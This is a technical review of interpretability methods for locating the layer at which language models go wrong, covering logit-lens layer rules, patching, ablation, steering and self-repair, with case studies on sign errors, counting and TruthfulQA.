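| Margin | +0.1 | −0.2 | +0.4 | +1.5 | +2.0 | +1.1 | −0.3 | +0.2 | −1.4 | −2.6 |

| Rule | Layer it picks |
|---|---|
| First layer with the wrong answer ahead | 2 |
| First wrong lead of at least 0.25 | 7 |
| Last layer that disagrees with the output | 8 |
| Crossing layer (the wrong answer goes ahead and stays ahead) | 9 |
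| Largest single drop in the margin | 9 |
| Peak wrong lead | 10 |
| Prediction depth (the top guess stops changing) | 9 or 10 |

The chosen layers range from 20% to 100% of the network's depth, so someone could call this error early or late while reporting every margin correctly.

The first wrong lead, at layer 2, is the weakest evidence of a takeover, since "basketball" leads for the next four layers. Requiring a minimum lead filters out small leads, but the resulting layer depends on the minimum chosen. A minimum of 0.15 still gives layer 2, while 0.5 gives layer 9.

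Temporary leads of any size do not affect the crossing layer. Deng (2026), in *Wrong Before Right*, reports the last layer that disagrees with the output, which is always one layer before the crossing. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, use the crossing only as a secondary check, because it is sensitive when the margin oscillates. If the margin at layer 8 were −0.2 instead of +0.2, the crossing layer would move from 9 to 7. The largest drop would also move from layer 9 to layer 7, because the fall at layer 9 would shrink from 1.6 to 1.2, less than the 1.4 at layer 7.

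The peak wrong lead would stay at layer 10, and Agarwal and colleagues prefer it for this stability. But the peak is the layer where the lead is largest, and a lead can keep growing for many layers after the wrong answer has moved ahead for good.

Prediction depth is the number of layers after which the top token stops changing. Belrose and colleagues adapted it from research on image classifiers, and *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) uses the same rule under the name "earliest commitment layer". Prediction depth compares the final answer with the whole vocabulary instead of a single rival. In the example, it is 9 if "baseball" ranks first from layer 9, but 10 if another word, such as "the", still ranks first at layer 9. With the same lens, it can't be lower than the crossing layer, because a wrong answer that ranks first is also ahead of the right one. It can be computed without knowing the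 right answer, but it doesn't show whether the right answer ever led.

Papers also define "peak layer" differently. Agarwal and colleagues use it for the layer with the largest lead. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) uses it for the first layer from which the wrong option's probability stays at least 0.05 above the right one's. In the example, the first definition gives layer 10, and the second gives layer 9 if the two answers hold nearly all the probability.

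### Rules for groups of questions

Some rules give one layer for a whole set of questions. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, compare prompts with correctly labeled worked examples to prompts with incorrectly labeled ones. Their "critical layer" is where the accuracy gap between the two first reaches half its final value. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, use a version of the largest-change rule. They rank the answer options at each layer, average the rank of the option the model finally chooses, and pick the layer where this average improves most. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compares the height of an average curve's peak with its height at the last layer to measure how far a lead fades.

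Averaging the margin over questions can hide the layer at which each one switches to the wrong answer. If half the questions switch at layer 12 and half at layer 24, the average margin falls in two steps. The largest-drop rule picks the layer with the bigger drop, which is the wrong layer for the other half of the questions.

### A peak before any layer has run

Agarwal and colleagues found a clear case in which the peak is misleading. They studied maths solutions in which a model wrote a plus sign instead of a minus, or the reverse, and matching solutions with the right sign. They applied the logit lens at the token just before the sign and tracked the lead of the sign the model went on to write.

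In Qwen 2.5 72B, that lead was often largest at layer 0, before any layer had run. The state there is only the input vector of the current token, which was a pair of closing brackets in 80% of the problems. This token's vector alone gives the minus sign a lead of 4.87 logits. Agarwal and colleagues observed an average lead of 4.80 at the token, and it was about the same whether the sign turned out right or wrong.

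For all 48 early peaks counted in Qwen on this task, the early lead disappeared in the middle layers, and the written sign went ahead for good only at 94% to 99% of the network's depth. A rule based on the peak alone would have placed these decisions at the very start of the network.

Leaving out the earliest layers prevents this particular mistake. Deng, for example, looks for temporary wrong leads only between 25% and 90% of depth.

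Agarwal and colleagues also leave out cases where the sign the model wrote leads by less than 2 logits at the last layer, because they consider the trajectories in those cases unreadable. This removed 377 of the 1,080 errors on their main task, calculating determinants. In the remaining errors, the wrong sign had a clear lead at the last layer, and closer cases might develop differently across the layers.

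### Restricting probabilities to the candidates

In early layers, most of the probability often goes to words that have nothing to do with the question. One remedy is to apply the softmax to the candidates alone:

π(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), where the sum covers only the candidate answers

*TRACE* (Ranade, 2026) uses this score for any number of candidates. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (Marín, 2026) uses the two-candidate version and calls it the "commitment ratio". With two candidates, the score depends only on the margin, so the final margin of −2.6 in the example gives "basketball" 7% and "baseball" 93%.

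The restricted score hides how much probability the candidates had in the full vocabulary. Full-vocabulary probabilities of 0.06% and 0.04% become 60% and 40%, the same as if the two candidates had held all the probability.

This affects any rule with a threshold. When the two answers have all the probability between them, a probability lead of 0.05 requires a margin of only 0.1. When they have a tenth of it, the same lead requires a margin of 1.1, and when they have less than a twentieth, no margin is large enough. A threshold on full-vocabulary probabilities will therefore tend to pick later layers than the same threshold on restricted probabilities.

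Ranade also uses the restricted probabilities to choose a "decisive layer". The rule divides the top candidate's lead over the runner-up by the entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread, and picks the layer with the highest result. With two candidates, this is always the layer with the largest lead, whichever answer is ahead. In the example it is layer 10, but if the final margin were −1.8, it would be layer 5, where "basketball" leads. The rule suits Ranade's purpose of recovering better answers from earlier layers, but it doesn't identify the layer where the wrong answer takes over.

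### Rescaling between the lowest and highest option

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, rescale the logits of four answer options at each layer so that the lowest option scores 0 and the highest scores 1:

score(x) = [z(x) − lowest logit] / [highest logit − lowest logit]

(They add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.)

Rescaling each layer's logits to run from 0 to 1 makes layers with very different logits easy to plot together, but it inflates tiny differences. Logits of 0.00, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 become 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, and so do logits of 0, 3, 6 and 9. An early layer that barely distinguishes the options can then appear to separate them as strongly as the last layer does.

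Rescaling doesn't change which option leads on a single question, so the crossing layer stays the same, but it can change which leads in an average over questions. Suppose that at some layer the right answer has the highest logit on one question and the wrong answer has the lowest, 9 logits below. On three other questions, the wrong answer has the highest logit and the right answer has the lowest, 0.03 below. On average, the right answer leads by 2.2 logits, but after rescaling the wrong answer leads by 0.5. Plotting the raw margins next to the rescaled scores would reveal the problem.

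### Subtracting a matched prompt

To cancel a lens's bias towards one of the two tokens, Deng uses pairs of prompts that differ in one element, such as a negation, and share the same candidate answers:

difference(ℓ) = margin on prompt A − margin on prompt B

If the lens scores "basketball" 0.5 too low at layer 7 on both prompts, the error cancels. In the ten-layer example, an error of that size would turn a true margin of +0.2 into the observed −0.3, creating the wrong lead at layer 7.

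Halawi and colleagues correct for popularity without pairing prompts. On tasks with two labels, they count the right label as the model's choice if its probability is higher than that label's median probability over the dataset. This requires the labels to be about equally common in the dataset.

Subtracting a control prompt's reading removes a bias only if the bias is the same size on both prompts, and it can't repair a reading with the wrong sign. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) therefore goes too far in arguing that comparison with a control removes any systematic bias because both readings use the same lens and target token. In the two-number network where a later layer swaps the numbers, the early margins are −0.8 for "right" and +0.8 for "wrong". Subtracting the second from the first gives −1.6, so the correction doubles the mistake.

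Deng's checks show that the choice of lens still matters after the subtraction. A tuned lens trained on the same kind of prompts made the temporary wrong leads smaller, while one trained on general text brought them back. Deng concludes that the first lens had learned to correct for the effect under study. In Llama, the average wrong lead was 0.72 with the logit lens, but only 0.023 when Deng copied the middle states into a neutral prompt and measured which answer they produced.

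The difference between two prompts' margins also doesn't show which margin changed. If prompt A's margin stays at +1 while prompt B's rises from −1 to +2, the difference (A minus B) falls from +2 to −1.

### Letters, words and parts of words

All these rules assume that the two tokens to compare have already been chosen. On multiple-choice questions, researchers usually compare the option letters. But a model may compute the content of an answer several layers before it links that content to a letter, and the layer where "B" and "C" cross would then show only when the link was made. The format of the labels also matters. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal saw a sharper change with letters or ordinary numerals than with Roman numerals on the same questions.

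On 96 short scenarios, Deng found that temporary wrong leads were about five times as large when scoring the full option phrases as when scoring their letter labels. Some of this difference may arise because a phrase's score adds up the log-probabilities of several tokens. Even so, a trajectory based on letter labels can miss much of the competition between two answers.

The same answer may also correspond to more than one token. In some of the cases that Agarwal and colleagues excluded, the sign the model didn't write was ahead at the last layer. This is puzzling, because the lens reproduces the model's output there and the models always wrote their top token. A minus sign with a space before it may be a different token from one without, and the lens may have tracked the wrong one.

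If an answer has several tokens, one must also choose how to score it. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reads only the first token, which cannot distinguish answers that start with the same token, such as New York and New Orleans. Ranade appends each candidate to the prompt, reads the state before each of its tokens, and averages the log-probabilities. Averaging keeps long answers from losing because of their length, but it can also rank a less likely answer higher. Suppose one answer is a single token with a log-probability of −2.0, and another has three tokens with −3.0, −0.1 and −0.1. The model is about three times as likely to give the first answer in full, yet the second has the better average, −1.07, because its last two tokens are easy to predict given the first.

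A trajectory can be meaningless if the tokens don't match the reading position. In Marín's study, the right answer's share stayed at 0.50 through every layer of Qwen2 1.5B. Marín thinks the more likely cause is that the tokenizer split the answers into pieces, so the reading came from the middle of a word, rather than that the model never favored either answer.

### The right answer in another language

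In the best-known case of a misleading token comparison, the model answers correctly. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, gave Llama 2 models four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as "fleur", which the model translated as 花 ("flower"). The researchers used the logit lens to track the probabilities of the Chinese word and its English equivalent, choosing words that are a single token in both languages.

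In the first half of the layers, neither the English nor the Chinese word had any noticeable probability. The English word then rose sharply around the middle and declined again, while the Chinese word gained slowly, overtook it and rose steeply in the last five layers. The pattern held for models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Judged by the margin between 花 and "flower", the model would appear to favor a wrong answer for many layers and correct it late, although "flower" has the right meaning throughout.

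Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers represent concepts, not that the model first translates into English. On their account, these concepts lie closer to English words because about 90% of the training text was English. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the states pointed mostly in directions that barely affect token scores until about layer 70 of 80, which fits this account. They avoided the tuned lens because it would have learned to show Chinese instead of English.

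When tracing errors, it is therefore safer to treat words with the same meaning as one candidate, for example by adding the probabilities of 花 and "flower" before comparing them with the words for "tree". Otherwise an answer could lead early only because of its spelling. If the right answer to a French question is "Allemagne" and the model says "France", only "France" is also an English word. It could therefore have a higher probability than "Allemagne" in the middle layers even if the model still favoured Germany there.

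## Testing whether that layer causes the error

A crossing layer is only where the lens first shows the wrong answer in the lead. The cause may be in a much earlier layer or at another token. Lincroft and colleagues point out that later layers can also depend on information that never appears among the lens's top tokens.

### Copying a state from a correct run

To look for the cause with activation patching, researchers need two closely matched prompts, one that the model answers correctly and one that it gets wrong. They copy activations from the correct run into the failing run, one layer and position at a time. They then copy in the opposite direction to see whether the model starts to get the first prompt wrong.

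If a patch repairs the answer, the two states differ in something that determines the answer. But the layer just before the patch may not have produced that difference, since a state contains everything earlier layers added. A narrower test is to copy only what one layer's attention heads or MLP added.

The layer that patching points to also depends on which position is patched. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, damaged parts of prompts and then patched in states from the intact versions. In a ten-layer model trained on number sequences, patching a damaged position at the first layer had about 20 times as much effect as patching an undamaged one. A few layers later, patching the undamaged positions had more effect, and in the late layers nearly all the effect came from patching the last position. Language models with up to 32 billion parameters showed a similar shift.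 So if a model errs because it misreads one word, patching that word will point to an early layer, and patching the last token to a late one.

Failed patches are harder to interpret. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026), a study of answers that change when a question is reworded, treats a low repair rate as a sign that the failure is spread across the network. Marín is more cautious, because patching one layer at a time can't distinguish a distributed cause from a local one that the test missed. Patching several consecutive layers together would help distinguish them. Apparent successes also need checking, as in StableLM-2 1.6B, where Marín's patches seemed to restore the right answer fully at every layer, even the earliest, and Marín therefore discarded the result as an artefact.

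### An error visible at layer 25 and repaired at layer 10

Llama 3.1 8B sometimes answers that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8. Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, found that the error depended on the prompt's format. The model was always wrong when the question used the labels "Q:" and "A:", and always right in a plain format ending in "Answer:".

The logit lens predictions for the two formats diverged at layer 25 of 32. In the plain format, "9" became the top token, while in the failing format "both" led with 36.5% and "9" had 0.3%. This showed that the model was about to start with a number in the plain format but not in the failing one. It couldn't show which number the model favored, since 9.8 and 9.11 both begin with "9".

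Sandoval then tried to repair the failing format. Copying whole states from the plain format around layer 25 produced gibberish. Copying only the output of the attention heads at layer 10 made the model give the right answer. The same change at layers 6 to 9 gave wrong or ambiguous answers, and at layers 11 to 28 it left the error in place. Copying in the opposite direction at layer 10 made the plain format fail.

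The split at layer 25 therefore seems to result from something that happened at least 15 layers earlier. Layer 10 may not be the origin either, because the formats differ from the first token, and the heads at layer 10 may only pass on what earlier layers computed from that difference.

The gibberish is weak evidence about layer 25, because the patch may have put many states on the wrong words. The patch matched tokens by position, even though the prompts had different lengths. Sandoval thinks the two formats produce incompatible states, but misplaced states would be a simpler explanation.

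The evidence for layer 10 is also thin. The repair worked in 1,000 out of 1,000 trials, but Sandoval ran the model at temperature 0, where it always picks its top token, so the trials mostly repeated one computation. Only two of the five number pairs tested produced the error in this format, and the repair failed on one of those pairs (10.9 and 10.11). The paper also reports that any eight of the layer's 16 even-numbered heads are enough for the repair, while seven never are. This claim is surprising and needs replication. The paper's appendix lists the "Q:" and "A:" layout as the format that works, which contradicts the main text.

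### Moving a state into a neutral prompt

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, use patching to find out what a state contains. They take a state from one prompt, insert it at a placeholder in an unrelated prompt, and let the model continue. For example, inserting the state at "Jordan" in place of "x" in "The sport played by x" would test whether that state is enough to identify the sport. To read a model's next token from a state, they use a prompt that repeats arbitrary tokens in pairs, which encourages the model to repeat whatever the inserted state represents.

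In four models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, from layer 10 onwards, this method predicted the model's next token better than the logit lens and a trained linear readout did. In the first ten layers, it did about as well as the logit lens. It can also produce whole descriptions. For the name "Diana, Princess of Wales", early states in Vicuna 13B led the model to describe a country in the United Kingdom, then a royal title, and by layer 6 Diana herself.

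The transplant separates the state from its original prompt, so nothing else from that prompt can affect the result. But the remaining layers still run and can add facts. If the state identifies only Michael Jordan, later layers may retrieve "basketball" after the transplant. A successful transplant therefore shows that later layers can produce the answer from the state, but the state may not contain the answer yet. Like the tuned lens, this can make the answer seem to appear at an earlier layer than it does.

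The method can also expose a false lead, as it did when Deng used a neutral prompt to check the logit lens.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues also used a transplant to repair errors in two-step questions, such as who runs the company that created Visual Basic Script. They selected 46 questions where Vicuna 13B could answer each step separately. It answered only 20% of the combined questions correctly. When they took the state at the end of the company's description and inserted it where the question about the CEO needed a name, accuracy rose to 50%. Since the model could answer each step separately, many of the errors seem to come from connecting the steps. However, a repair counted as successful if *any* pairing of source and target layers worked, while the ordinary run had only one attempt. The 50% is therefore a best case, and it doesn't identify a single responsible layer.

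### Removing a component or pushing along a direction

Ablation removes what a layer or attention head adds by replacing its output with zeros, with its average output over many prompts, or with its output on another prompt. If the wrong answer then no longer scores highest, the component was helping to produce it, directly or through later layers.

*Fragile Reasoning* counts a component as a cause of the failure if zeroing its output brings back the correct answer. But zeroing a component may also damage the model, and that damage can change the answer when two candidates are close. The inference is only safe if zeroing other components of similar size doesn't also bring back the correct answer.

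Steering changes a chosen direction and leaves the rest of the state alone. To weaken a direction d of length 1 in an MLP's output m, researchers compute

m′ = m − α · (m · d) · d

Setting α = 1 removes the MLP's contribution along d. Setting α = 3 reverses the contribution and doubles its size. A successful intervention at that strength shows that the direction can control the answer, but it doesn't show that the original contribution was necessary. Rana's moves between answer centroids were also steering.

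Steering experiments need several controls. Adding a random vector of the same size tests whether any change that large would alter the answer. Adding the original steering vector at another layer tests whether the choice of layer matters. Adding it on inputs the network already answers correctly tests whether the vector's direction is related to errors.

### 3,253 plus and minus signs

Agarwal and colleagues' sign-error study, published in November 2026, also combined ablation, patching and steering with these controls. It used 1,528 solutions with a wrong sign and 1,725 with a correct one, all from five open models with 14 to 72 billion parameters. The problems involved determinants of 4×4 matrices and integration by parts, a calculus technique. In one case, Qwen 2.5 72B did all the multiplications correctly but wrote a minus instead of a plus before one term, and answered 323 instead of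 83.

They used 1,000 of the cases to choose the layers and the steering direction. Before scoring the other 2,253, they set their predictions and pass marks for each model. Of the 29 predictions they scored, 23 held.

Under the logit lens, the written sign's lead peaked in the last quarter of the network in 72% to 97% of determinant errors, depending on the model, and in 70% to 100% of integration errors. These figures exclude cases with a small final lead. The lead mostly peaked just as late when the sign was correct. The main exception was Gemma 3 27B on determinants, where it did so for only 36% of correct signs. The lead therefore usually peaks late in these models, whether the sign is right or wrong.

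The model could have lost track of which sign came next at a much earlier layer, or at another token. Agarwal and colleagues argue that an error inherited from earlier layers would have been visible in the middle of the network, but the logit lens often misreads middle layers, and they read only the token just before the sign, so they could have missed it.

In most of the models, direct logit attribution assigned most of the contribution to a few late MLPs, such as those in layers 77 and 79 of the 80-layer Llama 3.3 70B. Some of these MLPs were "stamps", which pushed towards a minus sign regardless of which sign the model wrote. Others were "amplifiers", which pushed towards whichever sign the model was writing.

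**Ablation.** Ablating any single attention head had little effect on the wrong sign's average lead. Outside Llama, removing the plus–minus direction from any single MLP also had little effect. Removing it from five late MLPs together had a large effect in some models. On Llama's integration errors, this cut the wrong sign's average lead from 14.6 logits to 7.5. Removing the direction from random sets of five layers cut the lead by 0.3 logits on average, and by less than 1 in all 40 sets tested. The chosen layers clearly supported the wrong sign, but it kept its lead in 20 of 21 cases even without their contribution.

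In Phi-4, the random sets had a larger effect than the chosen set. On determinants, they cut the lead by 2.7 logits on average, compared with 0.2 for the five chosen layers.

**Steering.** Agarwal and colleagues then pushed two late layers per model away from minus. Their direction was the difference between the unembedding rows for the two signs, adjusted for the final normalisation. At α = 3, this flipped 13 of 14 held-out integration errors in which Llama had written a minus. The table includes the cases used to choose the layers, which gives larger samples:

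| Model | Wrong minus flipped, determinants | Wrong minus flipped, integration | Correct minus flipped, determinants | Correct minus flipped, integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42 of 121 (35%) | 21 of 26 (81%) | 131 of 138 (95%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| Mistral Small 24B | 62 of 185 (34%) | 69 of 91 (76%) | 92 of 147 (63%) | 86 of 114 (75%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 33 of 84 (39%) | 33 of 61 (54%) | 74 of 126 (59%) | 64 of 175 (37%) |
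| Qwen 2.5 72B | 11 of 39 (28%) | 13 of 35 (37%) | 66 of 159 (42%) | 0 of 50 (0%) |
| Phi-4 14B | 6 of 173 (3%) | 4 of 108 (4%) | 2 of 176 (1%) | 0 of 130 (0%) |

A push of the same size in a random direction flipped only 1 of 923 wrong minus signs. The effect also depended on the layer. In a separate test on single layers, a push at Llama's layer 79 lowered the written sign's lead by 1.83 logits on average, while the same push at layer 50 lowered it by 0.02.

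The push clearly controls the sign in four of the five models. But it also changes correct signs, and in Llama it flipped a larger share of the correct minus signs than of the wrong ones. It left all 72 of Llama's correct plus signs on determinants unchanged, so the direction seems to represent "minus", whether or not minus is right. In Mistral, though, it also flipped most correct plus signs. Some control over the sign is unsurprising, because the direction comes from the unembedding matrix and was applied close to the output. The results show which layers help produce the sign, but they don't explain why the model produced the wrong one.

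Patching in late outputs from correct solutions repaired very few errors. At Llama's layer 79, Agarwal and colleagues replaced the MLP's output with its average over correct determinant solutions, which fixed 27 of 189 errors. When they averaged only over solutions that had correctly used the same sign as the error, the replacement fixed just 8. Most of the 27 repairs therefore evidently came from the mix of plus and minus signs in the first average. An average over other problems also contains no information about which sign the current problem needs. Patching in a state from a correct solution to the same problem would be a fairer test.

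### Why Phi-4 resisted

Of the five models, Phi-4 had the most consistently late peaks, which fell in the last quarter of its layers for 97% of determinant errors and all integration errors. Phi-4 was also by far the hardest to steer, as Agarwal and colleagues had predicted before scoring the held-out cases. They conclude that finding where a model writes an answer doesn't tell us whether we can change it there.

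The push lowered the wrong sign's lead in Phi-4 by almost 9 logits on average on determinants, but the median lead in the cases the researchers examined most closely was 17.8. About 15 late MLPs contributed to that lead, and the two layers they steered accounted for only 19% of the MLPs' total support. Removing the contributions of all 15 lowered the lead by just 1.3 logits on average. Pushing one layer alone four times as hard flipped 12 of 57 determinant errors, but a push that large may simply overpower the model.

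In such a model, the crossing layer is only where the running sum of many layers' contributions changes sign. The error comes from that whole sum, so it would be wrong to blame the crossing layer alone.

### When other layers make up for a removed one

Ablation can also understate a layer's role because later layers compensate for its removal, an effect called self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied self-repair on factual prompts in a model with 7 billion parameters. It compared each layer's direct contribution to the top token's logit with how much that logit fell when the layer's output was replaced with the same layer's output on other prompts.

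The ablation should have had at least as large an effect as the layer's direct contribution, because it also removes anything that later layers use from that layer. For most prompts and layers, its effect was smaller. In one example, after attention layer 18 was ablated, attention layer 20 contributed more, and some late MLPs that normally lower the top token's logit lowered it less.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* found the same effect for single attention heads in several models, though the repair was usually incomplete. It occurred even for heads in the last layer, which have no later layer to compensate for them. Garg and Beck attribute the repair partly to normalisation. Removing a large output can shrink the number that normalisation divides by, which scales up whatever is left.

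*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) questions whether later layers really switch on to replace what is missing. Suppose layer 20 adds 2.0 logits to the wrong answer's lead, and layer 21 always cancels 40% of whatever layer 20 adds. Together they normally contribute

2.0 − 0.8 = 1.2

If we remove layer 20, layer 21 has nothing to cancel, so its contribution rises from −0.8 to 0 and the lead falls by 1.2 instead of 2.0. Layer 21 is following the same rule as before, even though the change looks like a repair. The paper supports this account with experiments on four instruction-tuned models and a well-studied circuit in GPT-2 Small.

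Removing attention heads may have two effects on the remaining heads. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten information-retrieving heads from Pythia 410M, one at a time. The backup heads contributed more, and the heads that normally suppress copied words gradually stopped doing so.

The crossing layer may still cause the error even if ablating it has little effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proposes removing the main components first and then testing which of the others have become important. This can reveal backup components that looked irrelevant in the intact model. A component's importance therefore depends on which others are still working, so a single ranking of layers by their contribution to the error can be misleading.

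### Adjacent layers that oppose each other

Layers also partly cancel one another's additions in ordinary runs, with nothing removed. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream across about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the additions of adjacent layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. At that similarity, the second of two equally long additions cancels a fifth of the first. The additions of layers further apart were mostly at right angles to each other or in similar directions.

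The second layer's output depends directly on the first's. When Patrawala and colleagues doubled what the first layer had added, the second layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed what the first layer had added, the second layer often wrote in that same direction instead, especially early in the network. The second layer also treated directions differently, almost completely reversing some and strengthening others.

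Patrawala and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that one layer promotes several candidates and the next uses more context to remove those that don't fit. If they are right, "baseball" could take the lead after layer 12 of the Jordan prompt as one of several candidates, and layer 13 could then remove it. Direct logit attribution would make this look like an error at layer 12 and a correction at layer 13, when the two layers were carrying out one ordinary step. If layer 13 failed to remove "baseball", the crossing would still be at layer 12, even though the failure occurred at layer 13.

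This kind of opposition could also weaken steering, because the next layer may cancel part of its effect, but it probably doesn't explain Phi-4's resistance. Patrawala and colleagues found no consistent opposition between adjacent layers in the Phi family. In the other families, it was strongest in the first two-thirds of the network, before the layers that write the signs.

Ablating a crossing layer by itself also changes what the next layer does, because neighbouring layers affect each other. A better test is to ablate the two layers separately and then together. If the joint effect clearly differs from the sum of the separate effects, the layers interact, and it makes little sense to assign each a share of the error.

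## What the trajectories of factual and reasoning errors look like

Researchers have described three main patterns in how a wrong answer develops across the layers. In the first, the right answer leads in the middle layers and a wrong one overtakes it late. In the second, the wrong answer takes the lead early and keeps it. In the third, a wrong answer leads in the middle layers, but the model still answers correctly. Most of the evidence comes from the logit lens, and only some of the studies tested their readings by intervening on the network.

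### A right answer overwritten late

In the best-known example, from 2023, Halawi and colleagues gave 11 models up to 40 worked examples of a classification task, such as judging whether a review is positive, followed by a new case to classify. The examples had the right labels in one version, while in the other every example of a given class had the same wrong label. They used the logit lens to measure accuracy after each layer on 14 datasets.

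In the early layers, the versions with right and wrong labels gave about the same accuracy. They separated at a critical layer, which was nearly the same across datasets for any one model. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, they separated at layers 13 to 14 on all but two datasets. After that, accuracy tended to rise with right labels and fall with wrong ones. On all but one dataset, the answer read from GPT-J after layer 16 was more accurate than its final answer.

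Halawi and colleagues then removed parts of the later layers. The table shows average accuracy, with standard errors of about 1.5 points:

| Model | Wrong labels, full model | No late layers | No late attention heads | No late MLPs | Right labels, full model | Right labels, no late heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 46.1% | 42.9% | 54.2% | 54.1% |
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 38.0% | 65.5% | 64.5% |
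| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 44.4% | 44.8% | 61.7% | 60.9% |

The "no late layers" column is another logit-lens reading, since the lens already leaves out the later layers, but the columns for heads and MLPs show the results of interventions. In GPT-J, removing the late heads recovered ten points and removing the late MLPs recovered almost nothing. In GPT-NeoX, no removal made a clear difference.

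The search for the responsible heads in GPT-J used a toy dataset to pick the five that attended most to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new case. Setting those heads' outputs to zero closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with right labels and prompts with wrong ones, averaged over the 14 main datasets, and reduced accuracy only slightly when the labels were right. Removing five random heads barely helped. The chosen heads raised the wrong label's logit by 6.5 more than the right label's, compared with an average of about zero for random sets of heads.

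This is good causal evidence that late heads copy false labels from the prompt, although removing those heads left most of the gap. The copying is less clearly an error, since continuing the pattern is a reasonable reading of the task when every positive review in the prompt is labeled "negative". The early layers' answer also seems to depend on the ordinary meaning of the labels. When Halawi and colleagues replaced "positive" and "negative" with "A" and "B" on one dataset, reading an earlier layer no longer gave better accuracy than chance.

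### Truthful answers in the middle layers

Late overwriting also seems to occur when the model isn't copying a wrong answer from the prompt. Ranade studied 15 models on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Asked what personality people born in the Year of the Snake have, all 15 ended on a false answer. But in most of them, at an earlier layer, the logit lens showed more support for the truthful answer that zodiac signs aren't correlated with personality.

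Ranade's correction method, TRACE, switches to an earlier layer's answer if the last layer is uncertain and the earlier layer separates the candidates much more clearly. On the zodiac question, it recovered the truthful answer in 12 of the 15 models. It left the answer unchanged in two of the others and switched to another false answer in the third.

That question is a favourable example. Over the whole benchmark, TRACE switched answers on 37.4% of questions and kept the model's own answer on most of the rest. The switches raised accuracy by only about 6.3 points. (Ranade gives their contribution as 2.1 points averaged over three benchmarks, but the other two offer only two candidates per question, so this type of switch never applies to them.)

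When TRACE switched to an earlier layer's answer, it could correct a wrong answer, replace a right answer with a wrong one, or replace one wrong answer with another. It switched on 37.4% of questions for a net gain of 6.3 points, so it corrected between 6% and 22% of all answers and made between 0% and 16% wrong. The models initially got about 70% of the questions wrong, so TRACE found a truthful answer in an earlier layer for at most a third of their errors.

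Ranade reports no regressions in 45 combinations of model and benchmark, meaning that overall accuracy never fell, though some individual answers may have become worse. When Ranade applied the same type of switch to all questions, including those with two candidates, accuracy fell in 25 of the 45 combinations. So answers from middle layers aren't generally more truthful than those from the last layer.

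The largest part of TRACE's improvement also isn't evidence that the models knew the truth. On a benchmark that asks models to choose between an accurate summary and an inaccurate one, 13 of the 15 models started below the 50% expected from guessing, and Phi-4 started at 26%. Accuracy that low suggests a systematic bias towards the inaccurate summaries, and anything that weakens the bias will raise it. TRACE raised Phi-4's accuracy to 56% by sometimes using the scores at layer 0, before any layer had run. Elsewhere, Ranade excludes layer 0 because its readings reflect the input token.

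Some of the truthful answers' leads on TruthfulQA may have a similar explanation. In one example from Qwen3 14B, the truthful answer leads from layer 0 to layer 39 and loses only at the last layer. At layer 0 the model can't yet have used the question, so the lead must have started as a bias of the readout. In Llama 3.3 70B, the method took its answer to the zodiac question from layer 3 of 80, a depth where logit-lens readings are usually unreliable. Ranade never intervened on the states, so it is uncertain how many of these errors involve truthful information that later layers override.

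### Counting errors

Counting offers a cleaner test, because the prompt contains everything needed for the answer. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) gave seven models lists of 3 to 15 items and asked how many items each list contained. The models made different mistakes on identical prompts. Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemma 2 27B often gave an even number when the right answer was odd, while Llama 3.1 70B's wrong answers were nearly always too low.

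When the models answered incorrectly, a linear probe on the last layer's state recovered the true count 85% to 96% of the time, depending on the model, compared with about 7% for a probe trained on shuffled counts. The number the model wrote was harder to recover, at 40% to 76%. In Qwen 2.5 32B, the logit lens showed support for the right digit in the middle layers, but later layers overwrote it.

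If the probe is right, the final state still contains the true count when the wrong number has the highest logit, so "overwritten" describes only the logits. But a list with more items also makes the prompt longer, so the probe may partly detect length rather than a count the model could use.

To test causation, Ait Hou and colleagues multiplied the output of one late MLP by −0.5, which reverses it and halves its size. On held-out errors with odd counts, this fixed 20% in Qwen 2.5 32B and 25% in Qwen 2.5 14B, but only 5.5% in Gemma 2 27B, which makes the same kind of mistake. In a wider test on Qwen, the change fixed 84 answers and broke 182. The MLP affects the count, but it helps more often than it hurts, so calling it the source of the error would be misleading.

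Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, make the stronger claim that models counting letters in words often compute the right answer and then suppress it in their last layers. They tested models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on questions such as how many times "p" appears in "apple". With answers of one, two or three, most models did little better than guessing. Yet probes at the last token of the word recovered the letter count with more than 80% accuracy at most layers.

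The probes don't establish the first half of that claim. Each was trained to count a particular letter, so it could succeed if the state only recorded the word's spelling. The model has to use the question to select the right letter and then carry its count to the end of the prompt. At that position, probe accuracy was consistently below 80%.

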